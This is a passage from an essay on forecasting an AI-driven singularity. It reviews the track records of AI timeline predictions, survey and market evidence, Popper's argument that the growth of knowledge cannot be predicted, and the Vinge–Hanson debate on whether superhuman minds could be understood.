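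One of Alexander's own rules fails for the same reason as the list of a hundred scenarios, because its answer depends on how someone chose to divide up the future. He says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If we apply this to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", the probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander's estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction doesn't come from this rule, and he admits that other people arrive at very different numbers. He does establish that uncertainty alone isn't evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either.

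### Prophecies of the end

Some critics put the singularity in a reference class of predicted events that never come. Commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, the novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes that people could rise to a higher state. He mentioned Marxism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the space colonies of the 1970s, and noted that such hopes often go with contempt for existing society. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, with a corrupt present world, a coming transformation, and a new existence in perfected bodies or as software. Farrell and Shalizi trace today's expectations to the science fiction of the 1990s, written decades before the language models that people now fit into the story.

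The usual reply is that a belief can resemble religion and still be true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel in which a terrible war leads to a better world. Szilard read the novel before he thought of the chain reaction, and atomic bombs were later built.

If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world whatever the facts, then the number who believe in a singularity is weak evidence for one, and we have to look at their reasons. Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and humanity was doomed unless it quickly grew wiser. He wrote that the alternative was "too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for a singularity but doesn't make one more probable.

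People who dismiss the idea can be just as predictable. In a mock scripture he posted to the 1998 email debate, Yudkowsky had each expert see the singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees a breakdown of the rules, the economist sees rapid but knowable growth, and those who study how ideas spread see "another apocalypse meme".

### What decides the comparison

Alexander shows how easily people can draw opposite base rates from history. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has wiped out humanity, so the risk from the next one looks close to zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded a less intelligent one, and says that the older species died out every time, so the risk looks close to 100%. (The second count is shaky, because some of these species lived at the same time for hundreds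 of thousands of years, and nobody knows what ended most of them.) He borrows the term "reference class tennis" for trading such comparisons, and recommends against doing it.

Every reference class rests on an assumption about which features of AI matter, and it is usually possible to state that assumption.

| Reference class | Usual conclusion | What AI would have to have in common with it |
|---|---|---|
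| Major inventions | humanity survives and benefits | it remains a tool that people direct |
| More intelligent species | the older species dies out | it acts for itself and competes with people for resources |
| Electricity | large effects take decades | its effects depend on many organisations changing how they work |
| Nuclear weapons | a breakthrough changes the world within years | a few well-funded groups can build it and use it alone |
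| Changes of growth mode | the economy soon doubles in months or less | it removes whatever limits growth now |
| Failed prophecies | nothing happens | people believe in it mainly because they want to |

Evidence can bear on the third column. How long an AI system can work without supervision is relevant to whether it remains a tool. How much a company can achieve with its own AI before anyone else adopts it is relevant to whether electricity or nuclear weapons are the better comparison.

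Different questions may also need different reference classes. Someone who wants to know when AI will change how hospitals work can reasonably start with electric motors, while someone worried about what one laboratory might do can start with the Manhattan Project. The first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, whereas electric motors took about forty years to provide half the power in American factories. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to follow either path should expect its largest effects in about seven years or in about forty. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because neither case gives any reason to expect those effects in about 23 years.

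## How have forecasts of a singularity fared so far?

Another way to judge today's forecasts is to see how earlier ones turned out. People have been predicting when thinking machines will arrive since Turing, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Nobody can yet compare a singularity forecast with the real event, so most of the record concerns easier targets, such as human-level AI, particular devices and test scores.

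### Two early dates

For Good's forecast to be correct, an ultraintelligent machine, better than everyone at every intellectual activity, had to exist by the end of 2000. No such machine existed by then. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

Good's forecast clearly missed, but how badly depends on the probability he had in mind, which he never gave. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. If Good meant 51%, his score is 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 anyone gets by always answering 50%. If he meant 90%, it is 0.81.

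Vinge was right that greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and as of October 2026 his window has a little over four years left. The criteria for a hit should be set now, because his talk leaves a lot of room for interpretation. He allowed people working closely with computers to count as superhuman, and said that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On the loosest reading, the event had already happened when he made the forecast. But he called an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, so a fair test has two parts. By the end of 2030, a system should outdo the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and technical progress should have become several times faster because of it. If superhuman AI arrives without the speed-up, the forecast will have been half right.

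Vinge proposed that a levelling-off in hardware would be a sign that no singularity was coming. That sign seemed to appear from about 2005, when processors stopped getting much faster at running a single sequence of instructions. But the cause was mostly heat, and chip makers responded by putting many processors side by side, which turned out to suit neural networks very well. In 2008, the slowdown would therefore have been a misleading sign of AI's prospects.

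### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two forecasts are too few to show whether people are good at predicting a singularity. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

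The dates in the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the range given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of it.

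Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from laypeople, rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how people reached their prediction, which labeled 62 predictions "expert authority". Some of those came from non-experts relying on what experts had told them, while experts who gave an argument for their date were put in the other group. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

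Predictions differ by forecasters' occupation. The medians in this table come from AI Impacts and cover predictions made since 2000. The percentages come from Armstrong's own reanalysis, which Grace published. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of tasks that people can.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
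|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers, the most specialised group, expect AGI nearly two decades sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to make a career of it. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this probably makes the group's forecasts earlier, though nobody knows by how much. The forecasts alone don't show whether knowledge or selection explains the gap.

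Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and suggested that recent predictions might suffer from the same faults. But only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012, which weakens the inference. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050, for example, could not have. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes a related criticism, but also finds that predictions from before and after 2000 look fairly similar in how far ahead they put AI. If the older methods didn't work, that similarity counts somewhat against the newer ones.

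People do tend to predict that AI is about twenty years away, though the tendency differs between laypeople and experts. Someone who predicted this out of habit would have been wrong in 1970 and might be right in 2012, without knowing any more in 2012.

The strongest part of Armstrong and Sotala's argument does not depend on the faulty column. According to research on expertise, experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades and faces the problem once. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and again found that experts were overconfident.

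### Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers

Kurzweil made many more predictions that can be checked, since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. He has claimed that 102 of 108 predictions came true, or 127 of 147 on another count. Armstrong asked outsiders to check the predictions for 2009. The harshest group of assessors put 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) concludes that he can't claim to be right more than half the time. That is still a decent score for non-obvious predictions made ten years ahead, but his assessment of his own accuracy looks very poor.

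Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. About 12% of the ratings were "true", another 12% "weakly true", and 52% "false". Some of the worst predictions were about virtual reality. All the raters who assessed them agreed that phone calls did not routinely include three-dimensional images projected through eye displays, and that nobody could buy a convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch. One of Kurzweil's best predictions was that privacy would remain a big political issue despite strong encryption, with databases recording almost everything people do.

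Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, calls Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, objects that this judgment comes from misusing the ratings. Luu's method averages the ratings for each statement and rounds the result, and only 3 of the 105 statements come out as true. Luu has a point, because volunteers could skip statements, so adding up all the ratings gives some statements more weight than others. But averaging is also biased, because a statement's average is near either end of the scale only if almost everyone agrees. This reduces the share of statements that come out as false as well as the share that come out as true. Only 32 of the 105 come out as false, or 30%, compared with 52% of the individual ratings.

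Luu separately scored an online list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate, while admirers had cited the list as 86% accurate. Gaps that large come mostly from different scoring rules. Luu counts a prediction as correct only if it came true as written, while Kurzweil's supporters also count those that came nearly true or a bit late.

Karnofsky's main evidence is the record of three writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Cowen had asked him how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against picking only those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose writers who were famous for their fiction, and paid the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and could be marked right or wrong, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On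 those the scorers considered difficult, the figures were 48%, 58% and 6%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ballet on life-size 3-D television inside slowly turning transparent cubes.

Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for judging whether that is good, and a hit rate alone can't provide one. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets, and Luu explains that Caplan waits for other people to say something unrealistic, then bets against it. Someone using that method will never foresee a huge change until it is nearly certain.

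Luu thinks people who predict well have deep knowledge of their subject. One example is the Microsoft executives who saw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. But Luu acknowledges that choosing the examples from memory could favour people who happened to be right. Microsoft's leaders were no worse informed when Steve Ballmer wrongly said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

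The failed forecasts most relevant to a singularity are those in which Kurzweil expected change to come too fast. In 2001 he expected remaining life expectancy to grow by more than a year per year within a decade, so that people could in effect live indefinitely. Luu traces this forecast to a worldwide rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years a year, mostly from poorer countries catching up, which Kurzweil rounded to "almost a half" and assumed would accelerate. Many singularity dates also rest on a rising trend, generous rounding and a threshold that changes everything. *Futurism's Track Record* finds futurists better at judging which technologies are feasible than at judging when they will arrive or what they will do to society, so the dates deserve the least trust.

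### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters sometimes expect too little of AI, as the best recent data show. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

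| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also couldn't beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The panel's median forecast was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

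The institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. A later round covered AI research and its possible feedback loops. The institute's report on that round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

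Daniel Kokotajlo has both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI developments. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. That praise comes from a collaborator, in a post promoting their next project. Two of the exceptions the post lists happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

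Progress has so far been slower than in his next scenario, *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project. The scenario has AI coding better than the best humans by March 2027 and superintelligence existing by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If progress kept to that pace from the date of publication, AI would code better than the best humans around March 2028, and superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029.

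The 65% is an average of very different results. Companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, while the speed-up AI gives developers scored only 17%. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, someone who had worked on the grading explained that this low score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. According to a reply from the AI Futures Project, its team wrote the scenario before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed programmers down, and so assumed too large a speed-up for early 2025. The team now thinks developers reached that level only in late 2025. AI did become a good deal more helpful to developers over the year, but it started from a lower base than the scenario assumed.

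One should also be careful about treating a scenario as a forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. By the time the story came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

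Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another case of forecasters overestimating AI results, this time for 2025. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to make more aggressive predictions. The errors therefore seem to depend more on who made the forecasts and what they already believed than on a general human failing.

### The forecasts people make now

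80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that all five had moved their AGI forecasts earlier in recent years and that none was especially reliable. Current medians range from 2028 to the next century.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of researchers, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. They answered in autumn 2023, before most of the progress that has since surprised forecasters. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has two long-running questions on general AI. The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports on a round of LEAP from spring 2026.

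| Source and date | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a modest Turing test, a test of common-sense language and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old Atari game quickly | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, does well on knowledge and coding tests, and assembles a complicated model car with a robot | October 2032 |
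| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
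| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition explain a good part of the spread. A system could revolutionise mathematics and still fail the second Metaculus question because it couldn't assemble a model car. The last two rows also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median panellist gives that an 80% chance, so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is somewhat later than 2050.

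But definitions can't explain all the differences between forecasts. In the survey of researchers, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median forecasts for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Many respondents evidently have no settled date in mind and come up with one when asked, and the wording of the question affects their answer. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts adds about as much to the total variation as disagreement between experts.

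The people answering also differ over what would happen once AI could do research. None of the rows in the table describes a singularity, because a machine could meet every definition there without technology improving any faster than before. In the researchers' survey, some respondents also rated how likely the explosion argument was to be broadly right. The version they read said that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback might make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half gave it at least about an even chance. Their answers don't date a singularity, since someone could accept the argument and still expect it to take a century for AI to take over that much research.

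### What bond prices imply

Survey answers cost nothing to get wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed in 2023 to look at people who lose money when they misjudge the future, namely investors in long-term bonds. Their argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + γg + m

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance that a catastrophe kills everybody. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times as rich in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and interest rates rise, so the test works without knowing whether superintelligence would be good or bad. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish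 also found in past data that real interest rates and later growth tend to move together.

In early 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% a year. The three economists concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI in the next few decades.

How strong is that conclusion? Suppose that the real interest rate is normally 3%, and that it will jump to 31% in ten years if explosive growth begins. The price of a thirty-year bond is an average over the futures that investors think possible, and the corresponding yields are:

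| Chance that explosive growth begins in ten years | Yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The yield hardly moves at first because the bond keeps nearly all its value in the futures without an explosion. So low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect one soon. But low rates can't show that investors put the chance below 10%, since a 10% chance would raise the yield by only a third of a percentage point, and government borrowing or a shift in monetary policy could change it by that much.

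The rate might also stay low even if investors did expect an explosion. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers would not expect to be rich, and those who feared losing their jobs would save more. Investors who thought everyone was about to die would gain little from a correct bet, because they would have little time to spend the winnings.

In a 2025 working paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a sharper version of the test by examining American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the formula above, this means that investors expected less growth, or thought extreme outcomes less likely, after seeing the new models. The study covers few releases, and a new model can disappoint people who had hoped for more. The result still counts against the view that markets are gradually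 pricing in a singularity. It counts less against the view that markets are wrong, but anyone who holds that view has to explain why so few investors with the same information have traded on it.

### How much a good record is worth

Ideally, we would ask the people with the best short-term forecasting records about the singularity. In the nearest equivalent, the Forecasting Research Institute compared its forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on the danger to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of the panel didn't lean towards either alarm or calm.

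That makes sense if the short-term questions don't bear on what people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. They could expect the same test results but very different dates for human-level machines, because they disagree about how much the tests relate to real work. If both sides gave a certain score an 80% chance, seeing that score should not move anyone from one view to the other, however impressive it is.

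A question can separate forecasters only if they answer it differently. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, that will count at least slightly against the superforecasters. Forecasters who disagree about a runaway in AI progress differ on how much each new system will speed up AI research. *AI 2027* made predictions about this, but the people grading them found them harder to mark than its other predictions.

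## Is the future beyond such a point unknowable in principle?

More data or better methods might have helped the forecasters who got AI wrong, but two well-known arguments, if they work, show that in some cases no data or method could help. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Vinge argued that people cannot foresee a world run by minds greater than their own. Writers on the singularity often merge these arguments, but they are independent. Popper's would hold even if nobody ever built a thinking machine, and Vinge's would hold even if the new minds discovered nothing and only used existing knowledge more cleverly.

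### Popper's proof

Popper (1957) wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against thinkers who claim to have found the laws of historical development, and so to know which stage of society comes next. Marx was the most important of them. Popper had published the main text in the 1940s, and in the preface to the book he admitted that it showed only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to refute it for "strictly logical reasons", a phrase quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which outlines the proof. In full, it goes like this:

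1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can then be no theory of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a theory, collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper supports it by arguing that no scientist or calculating machine can use scientific methods to work out today what it will only learn tomorrow. A machine that tried to calculate its own future results would finish only after it had produced them, which is too late for a prediction.

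This limit depends on who is predicting. A historian can say what Newton was about to discover in 1665, and an observer who knew the physics of the next century could forecast what our laboratories will find. Nobody on Earth has that knowledge. A superintelligence might know enough to forecast the discoveries of human scientists, but it could not foresee its own later discoveries any better than we can foresee ours.

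The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just done so. A blog post from the University of Turku (2020) gives an example from science. Anyone who predicted in 1901 that physicists would formulate the general theory of relativity would have had to know Einstein's equations, so the equations would no longer have needed to be formulated.

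The story works because describing a wheel is most of what it takes to invent one. Someone could have made a vaguer forecast, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without inventing the wheel, and it could still have come true. Relativity could have been forecast in a similarly vague way. Astronomers in 1901 already knew that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. A forecaster could have predicted that a new theory of gravity would account for the difference without knowing any of its equations. The guess would have been risky, since an undiscovered planet or a cloud of dust might have been responsible, but it was logically possible to make.

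Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, accepts that one can predict that scientists will make a certain discovery, but not what it will consist of. He connects this to a general trade-off between detail and security. Someone who judges a tree to be about 25 feet high can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Forecasts of science also become more secure as they become less detailed.

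Sometimes people lack the concepts they would need to make even a vague forecast. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* recounts Rescher's example of the ancient Romans, who could not have predicted how computers would affect society because they had never thought of a computer. People today do have the concept of a superintelligent machine, but they may lack the concepts for what it would invent.

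### Which forecasts the proof rules out

Popper's proof rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might influence them. In the same preface, he says that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. His proof therefore doesn't rule out a statement such as "if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is above 1, progress will speed up." Marx's defenders rely on the same exception. Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, mentions their objection that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable.

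Step 3 is also stronger than the first two steps justify. A quantity can depend on unforeseeable discoveries and still be fairly predictable. Patent offices can't foresee next year's inventions, but they can estimate how many applications will arrive and hire examiners accordingly. Drug companies expect roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials to win approval, though they don't know which ones will or why the others will fail.

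Scientists have sometimes even predicted the content of a discovery. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5. Germanium, which Clemens Winkler discovered fifteen years later, has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Popper could answer that the new idea was the table, which Mendeleev already had. That seems right, but it narrows step 2 to the claim that nobody can predict discoveries that need a new concept, and a great deal of research doesn't need one.

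The rate of technical progress can sometimes be forecast without knowing what methods will produce it. In 1975, Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. He could not have described the machines that now print the most advanced chips using ultraviolet light, made by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. His forecast still held for decades because it did not depend on how engineers would achieve it.

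But Popper also distinguished a trend from a law. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Nobody can test a claim about the direction of history, because there is only one history to observe. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper says that even the most careful observation of a single developing caterpillar will not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. Von Foerster's population curve was such a trend, and it failed when the conditions behind it ended. Popper's argument therefore permits forecasts of rates but gives no reason to trust them. A singularity is an especially difficult case because it is supposed to be a change of rate caused by new knowledge.

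Forecasts about limits are the most reliable. Popper thought of scientific laws as prohibitions, such as the law that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and he believed there were comparable laws in economics. A prohibition applies even to inventions nobody has thought of yet. New physics might overturn it, but physicists have usually found that a well-tested theory remains nearly correct in the range where they tested it.

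David Deutsch, a physicist who builds on Popper's work, has a stricter standard. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. Someone playing Russian roulette knows the possible outcomes and their odds. With the future of civilisation, Deutsch argues, we know neither, because the knowledge that will shape it does not exist yet. People in 1900, for example, could not have estimated the odds of nuclear power or the internet because they had not thought of them.

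Drug trials show that Deutsch's claim goes too far if he means it for every question that depends on future knowledge. Their results can be forecast because companies have tested thousands of drugs before. There is no such record for a singularity, and the percentages people quote are personal judgements. That need not make them worthless. *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* (2012) argues that a prediction is always a case built from evidence, not a proof, and that the evidence includes background and tacit knowledge that nobody can state as a formula. On that view, Popper has shown that forecasters of history can't have the certainty of a derivation in physics, but few of them claim it anyway.

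Whether Popper's argument applies to the arrival of AI that can match people at everything depends on whether building it requires a new concept. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that it would take a breakthrough in philosophy. If he is right, such AI resembles MacIntyre's wheel, and nobody can say when it will come. If bigger versions of known methods are enough, no concept is missing, and a forecaster can reason about chips, money and time. Szilard's case was in between, since he knew the mechanism but not which element would make it work. Experts who expect human-level AI in five years and experts who expect it in fifty may be disagreeing about which of these cases applies.

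### People and goldfish

Vinge sharpens the animal analogy from his 1993 talk, this time using a goldfish. A goldfish cannot understand people, however hard it tries, and he argues that people would be just as unable to understand posthumans (beings that have developed far beyond the human level). He concludes that an "opaque wall" lies across the future.

Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable drew the most frequent criticism in the exchange that Hanson organised in 1998. This surprised Vinge, because most people he had talked to before had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

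Hanson's own comment argued against the idea of a single ladder of intelligence on which each creature baffles those some way below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract. Humans have general language and can reason about things they have never met, including other minds. He pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if a person explains it in enough detail, and that groups manage systems too complicated for any one member. He saw no reason why the concepts needed to describe new kinds of mind could not be explained to us. In his account, our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than stopping at a wall.

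Deutsch later defended a stronger version. He thinks people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, so a superhuman mind could have only more speed and memory. This kind of confidence draws on the mathematical result that a person with enough paper, patience and time could carry out any calculation that a computer can.

The obstacle is time, because a person working at one step a second would need more than 30 million years to do what a machine performing a million billion steps a second does in one second. In 2016 three computer scientists used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Nobody will ever read the whole proof, but mathematicians understand exactly what it proves and have good reason to believe it, because other programs can check it. If superhuman minds produced many results of this sort, people,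 unlike goldfish, would know that there was a question, but they would often have to accept the answer without understanding the reasons for it.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, questioned the other half of the analogy by asking what small creatures actually fail to do. Insects have no understanding in our sense, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that includes us. Finney (1998) wrote that ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour. Butterflies avoid large animals, which saves some of them from people with nets. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans, without understanding institutions such as parliaments. Finney concluded that we might predict posthumans at the level that matters to us while missing most of what they think about.

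This is a good reply to the claim that we could know nothing, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Insects evolved among large animals long before people existed, so their instincts work on people only where people resemble those animals. Those instincts fail with new things, such as street lamps and insecticide. In 1875 the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, and by the early twentieth century it was extinct, probably because settlers had ploughed up the river valleys where it bred. The insects that live in our houses are the ones that did well alongside people. Unlike insects, people can notice that a model has failed and change it within a lifetime.

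Vinge suggested in one of his replies that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as a mind and might take it for a force of nature. That would not make it unpredictable, because people can predict things they don't understand, as sailors did with the times of the tides long before Newton explained them.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Some of Vinge's readers were more sceptical than he was. In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen wrote on the same email list that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could. Clemmensen said that he could look up the temperature or ask an expert, but that there were no experts on what motivates a superintelligence.

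The comparison with a black hole is better than either of them made it. A black hole has a real event horizon, and no signal from inside it can reach an observer outside. But in 1974 Stephen Hawking worked out from general principles that a black hole with the mass of the sun should have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Nobody has measured this, but physicists trust the result because it follows from theories that have worked elsewhere. They also use those theories to work out what they can't know about the inside. Clemmensen needed a principle about the behaviour of minds that was as reliable as Hawking's physics, and he was right that there wasn't one.

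Hanson also argued, without relying on physics, that knowledge doesn't stop applying after a particular date. People who understand banking know things relevant to banking after a singularity, and people in 1998 knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had. Insight grows gradually, so there is no point beyond which we know nothing. Clemmensen enjoyed the mathematical paper that Hanson offered as an example, but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how superintelligences would be organised and what they would want.

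Vinge weakened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable" and admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view. He had also come to find a less extreme possibility more plausible, that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with an enormous unconscious part that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People already rely on mental processes they are not aware of, so a mind like that is fairly easy to imagine.

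Vinge's own intuition still favoured the strong claim, however, as he said in the same reply. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a later talk, he still describes the other side of the transition as unknowable. He also preferred "singularity" to "horizon" for a reason unrelated to intelligence. A horizon moves as the traveller moves, so the word suggests that the same people will arrive and find the new view normal. Vinge doubted that they would be the same people. A child develops from an embryo, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. He thought the idea of a lasting self might not apply in a system whose parts are as intelligent as people and constantly merge and split.

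Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now could be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge expected a change that large within a few years of the first superhuman machines. If Hanson is right, much of the unpredictability comes from how much technology will have changed by a given date, so the early stages after the transition are easier to forecast than later ones. But if the transition is fast, those early stages will last only a short time.

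### Predicting the winner but not the moves

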